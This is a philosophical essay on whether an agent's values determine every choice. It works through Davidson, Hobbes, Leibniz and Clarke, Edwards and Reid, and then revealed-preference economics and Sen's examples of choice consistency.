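# Whether every choice is determined by the agent's values

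## The claim and its terms

The idea that people's choices follow from their values is common in the philosophy of action and far outside it. On this view, a man who says he values his health but never exercises values his comfort more. Economists use a related idea when they infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy. Some people go further and conclude that to choose is just to act as one's values determine.

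The thesis that values determine every choice contains two claims, and an argument for one may not support the other. The universality claim is that an agent's values determine every choice the agent makes. (An agent is any being that can act.) The identity claim is that choosing simply is acting as one's values determine, as a matter of logic and not only of fact.

The identity claim is the stronger, because it includes the universality claim and adds to it. It adds the converse, that every value-determined action is a choice, and it adds that the link could not have been otherwise. Write C for "is a choice" and V for "is an act that the agent's values determine". The universality claim is then

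∀x (Cx → Vx)

or, in words, everything that is C is also V. The identity claim commits its defender at least to

□ ∀x (Cx ↔ Vx)

where the box stands for "necessarily" and the double arrow for "if and only if". Philosophers like to illustrate the gap with hearts and kidneys. Suppose that every animal with a heart has kidneys and the other way round. Having a heart would still not be the same thing as having kidneys, and a novelist could describe an animal with only one of the two without contradicting herself.

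The two claims therefore differ in which counterexamples would refute them. A single real choice that the agent's values did not determine would refute both. An act that came from the agent's values without being a choice would refute only the identity claim. A purely imaginary choice that did not depend on values at all would also refute only the identity claim, provided that its description makes sense.

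### Choice, decision, intention and action

Philosophers use "action" for less grand things than the word suggests in everyday speech. It covers anything a person does intentionally, and some things done unintentionally. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar in the garden. On the most common way of counting, she did one thing, which was intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". If she had alerted him by sneezing, that would not have been an action, because the sneeze would not have been intentional under any description.

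An intention is the state of being set on doing something. Some philosophers used to analyse it as a desire plus a belief. Most philosophers of action now think it cannot be reduced to these, because people plan around what they intend, and wanting something does not commit anyone to a plan. A person makes a decision by forming an intention when they had not yet settled what to do. A choice is the selection of one option from two or more that the agent takes to be open. It can be made in thought months ahead, as when a student chooses in March the university she will enter in September, or in the act itself, as when a diner reaches for one bread roll and leaves another. Usage of "decision" and "choice" varies considerably. In the identity claim, "act" must include making up one's mind, since otherwise the student's choice in March would refute the claim.

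The best-known account of how actions depend on wants is the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson set out in a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. He called this pair her primary reason and held that it causes the action. He argued mainly from the fact that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, but be exercising to please his doctor instead. Davidson saw no good way to distinguish the reason the man acts on from the one he merely has, except that the first causes the action. Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons,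 actions, and the will*, a chapter on the fall and rise of the causal view, gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. As Speaks (2004) points out in lecture notes on the paper, the 1963 theory gives only necessary conditions, since a motive and a belief can also cause a movement that is not an action.

### What "values" can mean

A woman resolves in January to stop smoking. At a party in March, a friend offers her a cigarette, and she lights it. Nobody presses her, and she remembers her resolution. Did her values determine what she did?

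If a value is any motive, then an agent's values determine every choice. A motive, or in Davidson's term a pro attitude, is any state that inclines an agent towards an action. Davidson included desires, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and social conventions, and he counted passing fancies as well as lifelong traits. He said explicitly that a motive need not involve approval. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never, even when he gives in, believe that drinking it would be worth doing. The woman at the party has a craving and believes that lighting the cigarette will satisfy it, which is enough for her values to determine her choice in this sense. Dropping the cigarette because somebody jogged her elbow would not count, but nearly anything she did on purpose that evening would.

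A value judgement is narrower. It is the agent's judgement that something is good, or better than something else. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that a person can want something without judging it good at all. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing humiliatingly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. How far wants can differ from value judgements depends partly on what a desire is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out rival theories. On the most widely held of them, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, whether or not one believes it good. On another, to desire something is to believe it good, which would rule out cases like Watson's. A third group of philosophers takes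 desire to be a kind of appearance of goodness, which they distinguish from the judgement, much as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows that it is straight.

For the smoker, the answer depends on which judgement is meant. She may well judge the cigarette good in a way, because it will be pleasant and she likes standing on the balcony with the other smokers. Watson used tobacco to show that some pleasures are worth having only for people with the appetite for them. But if she also thinks, as she strikes the match, that it would be better to refuse, she acts against her comparative judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will.

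In another version of the evening, the craving or the wine changes her mind for ten minutes, and she sincerely thinks that a single cigarette is worth it. Her value judgement at the time favours smoking, but her value-system does not. A value-system is the fairly stable set of things that an agent holds to be worthwhile, with their relative importance. Watson identified an agent's values with the principles and ends that the agent would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good and defensible life. He admitted that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with such a worked-out conception, though he thought that everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are ready to defend. He also noticed that a desire sometimes colours a person's evaluations only for as long as it lasts. The smoker's values, judged by what she would put forward in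 a cool moment, are the same as they were in January, and they weighed against the cigarette in both versions of the evening.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, but the word is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences uses it for an agent's comparative evaluation of two things and distinguishes this from mere choice ranking, another everyday meaning. If the woman's preference is her comparative evaluation, it follows her value judgements, and she may rank refusing above smoking even as she smokes. If it is whatever ranking fits her choices, as it often is in economics, then she preferred the cigarette, and no fact about her state of mind could show otherwise.

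Lighting the cigarette shows that the smoker had a motive, and it determines where the cigarette falls in a ranking based on her choices. Concluding that her value-system puts smoking above health requires other evidence, such as what she thinks the next morning and whether she throws the rest of the packet away. Someone who insists that the cigarette reveals her true values has usually switched from one of these senses of "value" to another.

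### What "determine" can mean

The verb "determine" is as ambiguous as the noun. In its strongest sense, it means to causally necessitate, so that given the woman's values, her beliefs and the situation, lighting the cigarette was the only act that could have followed. This differs from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If determinism is true, past causes necessitated her act, but those causes may include her tiredness, the music and the distance to the door as well as anything she values.

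Davidson's theory is causal, but it does not imply that values necessitate choices. Davidson denied that generalisations linking reasons to actions could be sharpened into laws that support accurate prediction. A person can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing a law for predicting which blows will break which windows. Davidson thought that some law must cover each case of causation, but for actions he expected it to use quite different concepts, perhaps neurological or chemical ones. So the craving can have caused the smoking even though no law links cravings to smoking.

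In a much weaker sense, to determine a choice is to make it more probable. Suppose that the woman would accept a cigarette at one party in ten when she feels no craving and at six in ten when she does. The craving makes a large difference, but she still refuses at four parties in ten when she has it. Determination of this kind comes in degrees. In this sense, the universality claim means only that agents' values always make the choices they make more probable, and it leaves open how much other factors influence those choices.

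Values can also determine a choice in the sense that they provide the agent's reason for it. Suppose a smoker wanted nicotine and also wanted to talk to the man with the lighter. If she lit up for the sake of the conversation, that motive explains her act. It does not follow that she had to act on that motive, or that she would do so again next week.

Finally, something can be determined by definition. If "what she most wanted" means "what she acted on", then what she most wanted must match what she did. But as Watson remarked, saying that she acted on the desire because it was the strongest explains nothing in that case. Davidson considered a similar definition, on which wanting the light on means being in a state where one does anything one believes will turn it on. Wanting the light on and believing that flipping the switch will turn it on would then entail flipping the switch, just as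 "it is water-soluble and was placed in water" entails "it dissolved". He rejected the definition because desires also have other signs, such as feelings, so no single test defines them.

The identity claim, if true, is true by logic, but the "determine" in it can still refer to causation. Sunburn, for example, is by definition caused by the sun, yet finding out whether a given red patch is sunburn takes some investigation. A defender of the identity claim can likewise define "choice" as something caused by the agent's values, and would then have to find that causal link wherever people choose.

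### Why the claim tempts people

Someone who is asked why she took a job in Leeds will mention the salary, the hills or a sister who lives nearby. She will very rarely say that nothing about it appealed to her. Even the answer "no reason" seems to fit this pattern. Davidson suggested that people who say they did something for no reason mean that they had no reason besides wanting to do it. Values are also tied to choices by what it takes to hold a value. Watson pointed out that if an alleged value never inclined a person to act on it in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being her value. Because answers like these are always available, it is easy to believe that an agent's values determine every choice.

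The answers show that the person cared about something in the option, which makes it a motive and perhaps a reason. They do not show that her values as a whole favoured the job, still less that they left her no alternative. If she had turned Leeds down, she would have had an answer for that too, about the friends she would have left behind. Davidson observed that what later passes for the reason was often one consideration among many at the time. People can also be wrong about which consideration moved them. In his example, someone who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may sincerely name the nobler motive when the other one led to the act.

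The universality claim may still be true only in a sense that makes it trivial. Thomas Nagel gave this suspicion its classic form in 1970, in a passage that Pigden quotes at length in *A Niggle at Nagel*. Nagel argued that if the prospect of future happiness moves someone to act, we can rightly say that she desires future happiness, but only because the prospect moved her. On his view, the desire is a logically necessary condition of her action but need not have helped cause it. Pigden objects that this argument works only if wanting is not a causal notion, and he thinks it is one. If he is right, saying that the smoker wanted a cigarette tells us something substantial about what caused her to reach for the packet, even if the want follows from the fact that she took the cigarette on purpose.

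Four senses of "values" and four of "determine" yield sixteen readings of the universality claim. If "values" means a ranking that fits the agent's choices, and "determine" means fix by definition, the claim is true but uninformative about how people choose. If the claim means that a stable value system causally necessitates every choice, it is highly informative, but a single case of someone smoking a cigarette at a party against their stable values seems enough to refute it. It remains open whether any reading between these two is both true and informative.

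## Whether the strongest motive always wins

Few people act with only one motive. The woman who took the job in Leeds had motives for going and motives for staying, so the fact that she had a motive for going does not explain why she went. To explain such choices, several seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophers claimed that when motives conflict, the strongest always prevails. This is the universality claim with "value" taken in its widest sense. It goes further than the claim that everyone who acts has a motive, because it implies that somebody who knew the strengths of all her motives could have worked out in advance that she would go.

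### The last appetite

In the mid-seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes described deliberation as a sequence of feelings. Someone considering an action feels an appetite for it, then an aversion, then hope, then fear, until she either does it or comes to think it impossible. Hobbes defined the will as the last appetite or aversion in this sequence, the one directly attached to acting or refraining. Other animals have such alternating feelings too, so he concluded that they also deliberate and have wills.

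A swimmer on a jetty in April wants to dive, dreads the cold, wants to dive again, and dives. On Hobbes's account, her will was the final desire to dive, and her earlier dread was only an inclination. He argued that if passing appetites could make an action voluntary, passing aversions would by the same reasoning make it involuntary, so the same action would be both voluntary and involuntary. He also rejected the medieval philosophers' definition of the will as a rational appetite, because it would mean that no one could voluntarily act against reason.

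This definition guarantees that every voluntary act follows an appetite or aversion. But the last appetite need not be the strongest, and the swimmer may have felt the dread far more strongly than the wish to dive. The definition also doesn't help predict whether she will dive, because another appetite may always follow while she is still standing on the jetty, so no one can identify the last one before she acts.

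### Motives as weights

In 1715 and 1716, Leibniz exchanged papers with Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher and ally of Isaac Newton. Leibniz had compared motives to weights in a balance. In *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply*, Clarke objected that a balance is passive, whereas intelligent beings move themselves. He wrote that they do this sometimes on strong motives, sometimes on weak ones, and sometimes when no option is better than another.

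In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fifth Paper*, Leibniz granted that the comparison of motives to weights on a balance was loose. Strictly speaking, the mind acts, and its motives are its dispositions to act, which include passions and the traces of earlier impressions as well as reasons. Anyone who thinks that the mind can prefer a weak motive to a strong one must therefore imagine the mind as separate from its motives, with another disposition to accept or reject them. Leibniz thought that there could be no other disposition because the motives already included them all, so a mind that preferred the weaker inclination would be acting against itself.

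Suppose a hungry monk refuses bread during a fast. Clarke could say that the monk acted on a weak motive, his vow, against a strong one, his hunger. Leibniz would add up everything in the monk that favoured refusing, such as pride, habit and fear of the abbot, and conclude that together these outweighed the hunger. This may well be true of many monks, but the claim becomes hard to test if "motive" covers every disposition that could contribute to a refusal. Even if a monk refused without pride, habit or fear, Leibniz could infer from the refusal that some other disposition had outweighed his hunger.

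Clarke, in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*, used "motive" more narrowly, for what the agent has in view. He held that the mind is passive when it perceives this and active when it then acts on it. He complained that Leibniz had confused the motive with the agent's power of acting, which left the mind no more active than a balance that could perceive. So they disagreed partly about a word, and partly about whether the real cause of an action is the agent or a sufficient reason operating on the agent. Examples like the monk could not settle the second question, because Clarke did not explain how to tell that a motive was weak when somebody had acted on it.

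Clarke also accused Leibniz of making every choice necessary. Leibniz replied that motives "incline without necessitating". An event is absolutely necessary, in his terms, only if its opposite implies a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a story in which the monk eats the bread. Yet Leibniz thought it certain that every mind follows its strongest inclination, and he called this certainty moral necessity. Write S for "the monk is most strongly inclined to refuse" and R for "the monk refuses". Then there are two things that one might call necessary:

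□ (S → R)

□ R

Leibniz clearly denied that R is necessary by itself. Even if the conditional is a truth of logic, R is not, because the monk might have been most strongly inclined to eat. Leibniz's view of the conditional, which a defender of the identity claim needs, is less clear. He implied that it was not a matter of logic when he classed the mind's obedience to its strongest inclination as moral necessity. But *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper* also calls a will without any motive "inconsistent with the Definition of the Will". If motives by definition include every disposition to act voluntarily, then acting against the strongest of them begins to look like a contradiction too.

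### Edwards on what appears most agreeable

The colonial Massachusetts theologian Jonathan Edwards gave a fuller defence of the claim in *Freedom of the Will* (1754). In the section *Concerning the Determination of the Will*, he defined a motive as everything that moves the mind to a choice, taken together. He defined its strength as its "previous tendency" to produce the choice, meaning its tendency before the choice occurs. Edwards argued that nothing can attract the mind unless it appears good. By "good" he meant only agreeable or pleasing, which included relief from something unpleasant. He concluded that the will always follows the greatest apparent good.

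Edwards gives the example of a drunkard with liquor in front of him, who judges that the misery to follow will be worse than going without now. Edwards argues that if the man drinks anyway, it is because drinking appears more agreeable to him at that moment, all things taken together. The man is choosing between two present acts, drinking and leaving the liquor alone, and the later misery is only a remote object of his choice.

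Edwards listed several things that make an option more agreeable. People like a pleasure better if it is near, if they are confident of getting it, and if they have a lively idea of it, as someone has of a fruit that he is already tasting. Temperament, education and mood also matter. When these considerations conflict, the agreeableness of an option is "some way compounded" of how good the person judges it, how probable she thinks it and how vividly she imagines it. One could write this as

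A = f(g, p, v)

where A is agreeableness and rises with each of the three quantities in the brackets. Edwards did not specify the function f. His account therefore favours an option that is ahead in every respect, but gives no forecast when a vivid small pleasure competes with a faint large one, which is roughly the drunkard's situation.

In this account, reason is one influence among others. Judging that refusing the drink would be best in the long run makes refusing more agreeable, but other influences can outweigh that judgement. Edwards therefore denied that the will always follows reason, and he could have explained the smoker who lights up against her better judgement. He accepted that the will follows the understanding, but only if "the understanding" includes everything that the mind perceives or feels about the options.

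In one passage Edwards came close to the identity claim. He preferred to say that the will "is as" the greatest apparent good rather than that this good determines the will, because an option's appearing most agreeable and the mind's preferring it "seem scarcely distinct". If they are the same thing, one cannot cause the other, just as being a bachelor cannot cause a man to be unmarried. So on Edwards's account, the smell of the rum and the drunkard's lively idea of its taste cause drinking to appear most agreeable. That appearance is his choice, or very nearly, and it causes him to lift the glass.

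This near-identity helps to explain why Edwards found it absurd to deny his claim. He argued that to say people do what pleases them but not what is agreeable to them is to say that they do what they please and do not do what they please. However, "doing as one pleases" often means doing what one chooses. A woman who gets up at four to drive a neighbour to hospital does as she pleases in the sense that nobody makes her, but getting up may not have appeared more agreeable to her than staying in bed. Edwards could answer that she would have felt uneasy lying there. He may be right, but showing it would require evidence about her beyond the fact that she got up.

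### The regress argument

Edwards argued against the Arminians, Protestants who, by his account, held that people deserve praise or blame only if their wills determine themselves. In *Showing the manifest inconsistence of the Arminian notion of Liberty of Will*, he tried to show that this view contradicts itself.

1. A choice is free only if the will determined it. (Edwards grants this for the sake of the argument.)
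2. When the will determines something, a person determines it by choosing. That is how the will directs a hand or a foot, and Edwards recognised no other way in which it could direct anything.
3. So for every free choice, an earlier choice determined it.
4. If the earlier choice was not free, the later one was not free either.
5. So the earlier choice must also have been free, and a still earlier choice must have determined it.
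6. A series of choices has a first member.
7. No choice came before the first member, so the will did not determine it and it was not free. By step 4, no later choice in the series was free.

Edwards illustrated this with a series of five choices, each of which determines the next. If something other than the will fixed the first, the will is not the original source of the fifth, and the same would be true of a series of ten thousand. He compared the series to a chain in which every link pulls the one behind it. If something outside the chain pulls the first link, the chain does not move itself, even though links pull the rest of it.

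In *Several supposed ways of evading the foregoing reasoning considered*, Edwards examined ways his opponents might defend a self-determining will, including one he admitted inventing himself. On that proposal, the power of willing determines a choice without any prior act. He answered that to use a power of choosing is to choose, so there is a prior act after all. Another proposal is that the determining act and the choice happen at the same moment. Edwards replied that even if all the links of a chain start moving together, the first link still moves the second, so the series still has a first member. If the determining act is the choice itself, then the choice causes itself, which he thought absurd. Finally, if the choice has no cause at all, he argued, then nothing determines it, and talk of a self-determining will is meaningless.

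The argument is strong against anyone who accepts step 2, but it gives little direct support to the claim about motives. It shows that people cannot have chosen every free choice through an earlier one. Something else, such as the strongest motive, tiredness or a drug, might still determine a given choice, or perhaps nothing does. Edwards argued separately that uncaused choices are impossible, but even if he was right, the cause could be tiredness rather than the strongest motive.

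To deal with that, Edwards needed his further premise that nothing can move the mind except as the mind perceives it. In *Concerning the Determination of the Will*, he suggested that a person's state of mind affects choice only by changing how options look to her, or how vividly she pictures them. This is a factual claim that could be false. A tired shopper may take the first item on a list more often than a rested one, and we would have to investigate whether the first item looked better to her.

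Clarke would have rejected step 2 instead. If an agent can cause a choice without first choosing to, the regress never starts. In reply to a similar suggestion, Edwards argued that causing or directing something is itself an act, which must come before its effect. Modern philosophers of free will still dispute whether he was right.

### Reid's question about strength

Thomas Reid, in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2004), asked what "strongest" means. Motives of the same kind are easy to compare, since a large bribe plainly tempts people more than a small one. Ranking duty against ambition, or money against fame, is much harder. Reid thought that people must measure the strength of such motives either by which of them prevails or by some other standard. If the strongest motive is by definition the one that prevails, the claim that the strongest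 motive always wins is true but trivial, because it means only that the prevailing motive prevails. If there is another standard, defenders of the claim have to say what it is and show that the motives it ranks highest do prevail.

Reid complained that nobody who relied on the claim that the strongest motive always wins had tried to explain "strongest". That was unfair to Edwards, who more than thirty years earlier had defined strength as previous tendency, though he gave no way to measure it. Edwards had also remarked that a mistake in his explanation of strength would not overthrow his position, which "carries much of its own evidence with it". Reid's dilemma suggests that he was confident because anyone who has come to use "strongest" for whichever motive prevails will find the claim obvious, however people actually choose.

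Nagel is suspicious of desires that we ascribe to someone merely because she acted, and the same suspicion applies to claims about which desire was strongest. Even if Pigden is right that "she wanted to go to Leeds" is a claim about causes, it does not show that she wanted to go more than she wanted to stay. If we say so only because she went, the comparison does not explain why she went instead of staying.

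Reid considered the reply to his dilemma that strength is what causes a motive to prevail, and that we infer it from this effect, just as we infer that the heavier weight is the one that lowers its side of the scale. He answered that this assumes what the defender has to prove, that motives are the only causes of action. He compared motives to lawyers and the agent to a judge. If the judge rules for one lawyer's client, that lawyer was not necessarily the more powerful advocate, because the judge made the decision. According to *Human Motivation in Thomas Reid*, Reid held that motives only advise and that an agent has to cause the action.

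Still, we can use a scale to infer which of two weights is heavier without defining "heavier" as "whatever went down this time". If a brass weight outweighs a lead one, we can check the result by hanging both from a spring, or by predicting that the brass will also outweigh a third weight that the lead has outweighed. Motives might work in the same way. Suppose a man gives up a concert for a football match, and on another day gives up a football match for a day's fishing. If his motives have stable strengths, he should also give up the concert for the fishing, and this prediction could turn out to be false. A defender can therefore use choices to estimate the strength of motives, provided she tests the estimates on choices she has not yet seen.

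Reid then proposed two tests of his own for a motive's strength. By what he called the animal test, the stronger of two appetites or passions is the one that takes more effort to resist. By the rational test, the strongest motive is the one that best serves duty and real happiness. He believed that the strongest appetite always prevails in other animals, because they have no self-control, but that in human beings the strongest motive does not always prevail, whichever test is used. A hungry man who gives away his last loaf acts against the motive that is harder to resist. A man who spends the rent on drink acts on the motive that is weaker by the rational test. In *The Division of Motives, Into Rational and Animal*, the American theologian Archibald Alexander granted that the distinction between animal and rational motives was real, and took Reid to mean that no one can compare the influence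 of the two kinds.

Reid's examples show that neither measure works by itself, but Edwards put appetite and reason on the same scale, and a combined measure might still work. Suppose that before dessert a dieter rates, out of ten, how hard it will be to resist and how firmly she judges that she should refuse it. On Monday the scores are 6 and 4, and she refuses. On Tuesday they are 5 and 4, and she eats it. Let one point of judgement offset k points of appetite. Monday's refusal requires 4k > 6, so k must be above 1.5. Tuesday's lapse requires 4k < 5, so k must be below 1.25. If the scores are accurate and complete, no fixed value of k fits both days.

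The defender may say that k was lower on Tuesday because the dieter was tired. That is plausible, and the defender can check it by recording how tired the dieter is before dinner on other days. But if the defender infers the lower k from the empty plate, she is again measuring a motive's strength by whether it won.

Reid also thought that people sometimes resist their only motive out of wilfulness, caprice or obstinacy. He said it would be amazing if every language had names for these and they did not exist. This is weak evidence, since languages also have names for ghosts, and a defender of the view that the strongest motive always wins will count obstinacy as a motive anyway. Reid's examples of trivial actions are better. He said that he did many small things every day for which he could find no motive, even on careful reflection, and that someone paying a shilling from a purse of equally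 good coins has no motive to choose one over another. He expected Leibniz to reply that there was a motive of which he was not conscious. Reid called this an arbitrary supposition, and compared it to being convinced by an argument that had never entered one's mind. The comparison suits rational motives better than appetites, because hunger can make a man short-tempered before he realises he is hungry. But someone who noticed his temper and knew he had missed lunch would have evidence of his hunger apart from what he then chose.

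### Measuring strength before the choice

A fair test of whether the strongest motive always wins would measure the strength of people's motives before they choose. A researcher could ask volunteers to rate snacks from one to ten, or to state the most they would pay for each, and the next day let them choose between pairs. If the claim is true and these measures capture all the motives that matter, the volunteers should always take the snack they valued more.

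Suppose that volunteers choose the snack they rated higher in nine pairs out of ten. That would be good evidence that what people want influences what they choose, but the remaining pairs would be ambiguous. Some volunteers may have rated carelessly, changed their minds overnight, taken whichever snack was nearer, or acted on the weaker motive. The researcher can narrow down these explanations by collecting the ratings twice before any choice is made, to see how much they vary, and by placing the snacks at random. If most of the exceptions involve snacks with almost equal ratings, small measurement errors are a good explanation. If volunteers often take a snack that they have twice rated five points lower, that would be evidence against the claim that the strongest motive always wins, at least for motives as the ratings measure them.

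Questionnaires about general values, such as how much someone values tradition or security, measure a person's value-system rather than their motives at a particular moment. If scores on such a questionnaire correlated at 0.3 with the behaviour that expresses the value, they would account linearly for 9 per cent (0.3²) of the variation in that behaviour. This result would count against the view that stable values fix every choice, but not against Edwards's view, since he expected the same thing to seem agreeable to a person on one day and not on another.

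One advantage of brain recordings is that researchers can take them moments before a choice. If a signal is larger for options people find attractive and predicts what they pick, it might reflect the strength of their motives. It might also reflect attention, or an early stage of the choice itself, in which case the researchers would only have detected the outcome a little sooner. To tell these apart, they could check whether the signal also predicts how much people will pay for an option when it is the only one offered, and whether changing the signal changes the choice.

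Reid would have expected some of these predictions to succeed. He granted that we infer people's actions from their motives, often with great probability though never with certainty. He pointed out that people with free will would presumably use it to get what pleases them, or what they think is good for them, so they would be fairly predictable too. A high rate of success would support the claim that motives make choices more probable, which Reid could accept. Someone who thinks the strongest motive always prevails must also explain the failures, using evidence of a stronger motive that does not come from the choice itself.

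## Reading values off choices

Someone who asks for evidence of a motive's strength other than the choice itself assumes that the strength exists independently of the choice. Several twentieth-century economists dropped this assumption. They treated a person's preferences as a pattern in her choices, so her choices follow her preferences by definition.

### Revealed and demonstrated preference

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to remove the concept of utility, which he regarded as leftover psychology, from the theory of consumer demand. He used only prices and purchases. Suppose bread costs £2 a loaf and cheese £4 a block, and a shopper spends £20 on four loaves and three blocks. She could have bought six loaves and one block for £16, but didn't. In Samuelson's later phrase, she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought.

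The next week, bread costs £3 and cheese £2, and she spends £20 on six loaves and one block, though her old basket would have cost £18. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who buys one basket when she could afford another never buys the second when she could afford the first. Samuelson's theory rules out such a pair of choices, so till receipts could refute it.

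The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Human Action* (1949) that a person's scale of values appears only in action and does not exist apart from it. He denied that someone who takes a over b, b over c, and then c over a is irrational, because no two acts happen at the same time and the scale may have changed between them. His American follower Murray Rothbard called the idea "demonstrated preference" in a 1956 essay, and criticised Samuelson for assuming that preferences stay constant from one purchase to the next. Rothbard held that a purchase shows only how the buyer ranked her options at that moment.

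This view comes closer to the identity claim than anything in Edwards. If a person's scale of values consists only in the choices that display it, she cannot choose against it. But then Mises and Rothbard cannot use the shopper's first purchase to predict her second, and Reid's complaint about the word "strongest" applies to them in full. They also cannot explain a purchase as the effect of a ranking, because on their view the ranking consists in the purchase.

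### When a utility function exists

Samuelson's successors worked out exactly which patterns of choice fit a stable ranking. Call any set of available options a menu, and let C(S) be the option or options that an agent would choose from menu S. A utility function u, which gives each option a number, represents her choices if, for every menu,

C(S) = {x ∈ S : u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y ∈ S}

or, in words, if she always chooses whatever has the highest number on the menu. Only the order of the numbers matters.

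If there are finitely many options and we know what the agent would choose from every menu, such a function exists exactly when her choices meet two conditions. The first, contraction consistency, requires that if she would choose an option from a menu, she would still choose it after other options are removed. The second, expansion consistency, requires that if she would be equally willing to choose either of two options from a menu, adding more options does not leave her willing to choose only one of the two.

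Ann and Ben choose among tea, coffee and milk:

| Menu | Ann takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | tea | tea |
| coffee, milk | coffee | coffee |
| tea, milk | tea | milk |
| tea, coffee, milk | tea | tea |

A utility function can reproduce all of Ann's choices. Giving tea 3, coffee 2 and milk 1 works, and so does giving them 900, 2 and −5. Ben's choices don't fit any utility function, because it would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(milk) > u(tea), which is impossible. He takes tea from the full menu but milk when coffee is removed, which violates contraction consistency. Any other choice from the full menu would also have violated it, since he rejects each drink in one of the pairs.

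An observer who had seen only Ben's three choices from pairs would have found no violation of contraction consistency, because the only smaller menus contain a single drink. For incomplete records like this, economists use Hendrik Houthakker's 1950 strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length.

Ann's utility function summarises her choices. She need not consult it, and nothing in her head need resemble it. The claim that everyone's choices fit some such function is still informative, because people like Ben would be counterexamples. This is one reading of the universality claim that is neither trivial nor hopeless, but it concerns only the pattern of people's choices and leaves open what causes them.

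### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely takes nothing from a fruit basket that holds only one apple, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two.

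Write n for taking nothing, and a and b for taking one apple or the other. Then

C({n, a}) = {n}

C({n, a, b}) = {a}

The guest's first choice requires u(n) > u(a) and her second requires u(a) > u(n). Like Ben, she has broken contraction consistency, but her behaviour makes sense. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, distinguishes two claims in Sen's paper: that no formal consistency condition is compelling without exception, and that such a condition is compelling only given some assumptions about preference. The guest's case is good evidence for the first claim. It also gives us some reason to ask Ben what he was trying to do before we call him confused.

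In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a man to tea, and he accepts rather than stay at home. Had the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have stayed at home. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) explains this with one fixed ranking of outcomes. The man likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and finally cocaine itself. When the offer is only tea, he doesn't know which kind of house it is. He learns this from the offer of cocaine, so his choice changes while his values stay the same.

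To account for the guest, Bossert and Suzumura add a list of prohibitions, each naming an option that some norm forbids on a particular menu. A rational agent then chooses the best of the permitted options. The guest's list needs one entry, which forbids taking the apple when it is the only one. She can then prefer an apple to nothing on every menu. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on the list beyond requiring it to permit at least one option on every menu. Their method works well if we know the norms of the dinner table beforehand. But someone who writes the list after seeing the choices can explain any behaviour by forbidding everything on each menu except what the person took.

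Good manners count as a motive in the wide sense, so the guest's values may well have determined both of her choices. Her case is still a problem for anyone who wants to infer from those choices how she ranks the things in the basket.

### Redescribing the options

The natural reply is that we described the guest's options badly, because taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving another. If taking an apple and leaving another has utility 2, taking nothing has utility 1, and taking the last apple has utility 0, then both of her choices maximise utility.

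This seems right about the guest, but the same move works for everybody. Let the description of each option include the whole menu on which it appears, so that "tea when milk is the alternative" and "tea when coffee is the alternative" are different options. Then define

u(x, S) = 1 if the agent chooses x from S, and 0 if not.

No option now appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict. Ben maximises this function, and so does a man who settles everything by rolling dice. If someone changes his mind about the same menu between Monday and Tuesday, we can add the day to the description too. If we can redescribe options without limit, no choice could count against the theory, so we learn nothing about the person when it fits.

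A defender therefore needs a rule for when two options count as different. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that outcomes should be distinguished only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Presumably, leaving fruit for other people is such a difference and having coffee on the menu is not. But applying this rule requires judging what is worth caring about, which is the sort of external information Sen said the theory would need.

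We can also fix the descriptions first and then make predictions. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she should also leave the last pear, and she should happily eat the last apple when she is alone at home. If she leaves the apple at home too, that is evidence against the description.

### Commitment and belief

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objected to using a single ranking to represent a person's choices, preferences and welfare. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone miserable and he acts to stop it, he acts from sympathy, and success will make him feel better. If it doesn't make him feel worse off but he acts to stop it because he thinks it is wrong, he acts from commitment. Commitment can lead a person to choose an option he believes will be worse for him than another available one.

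Sen retold a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and the other takes the large one. The first boy complains that this was unfair. The other asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The other boy replies that he has no grounds for complaint, because he got the small one. Sen pointed out that if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it on principle while wanting the large one.

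If "values" covers principles, the boy's hypothetical choice would still have come from his values. So commitment is not a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim that values determine every choice. But it does count against inferring that someone who chooses a small apple would enjoy it more or be better off with it. Sen suggested that people also rank their own preference rankings, as when someone wishes he liked meat less, and no record of what he eats would show that wish.

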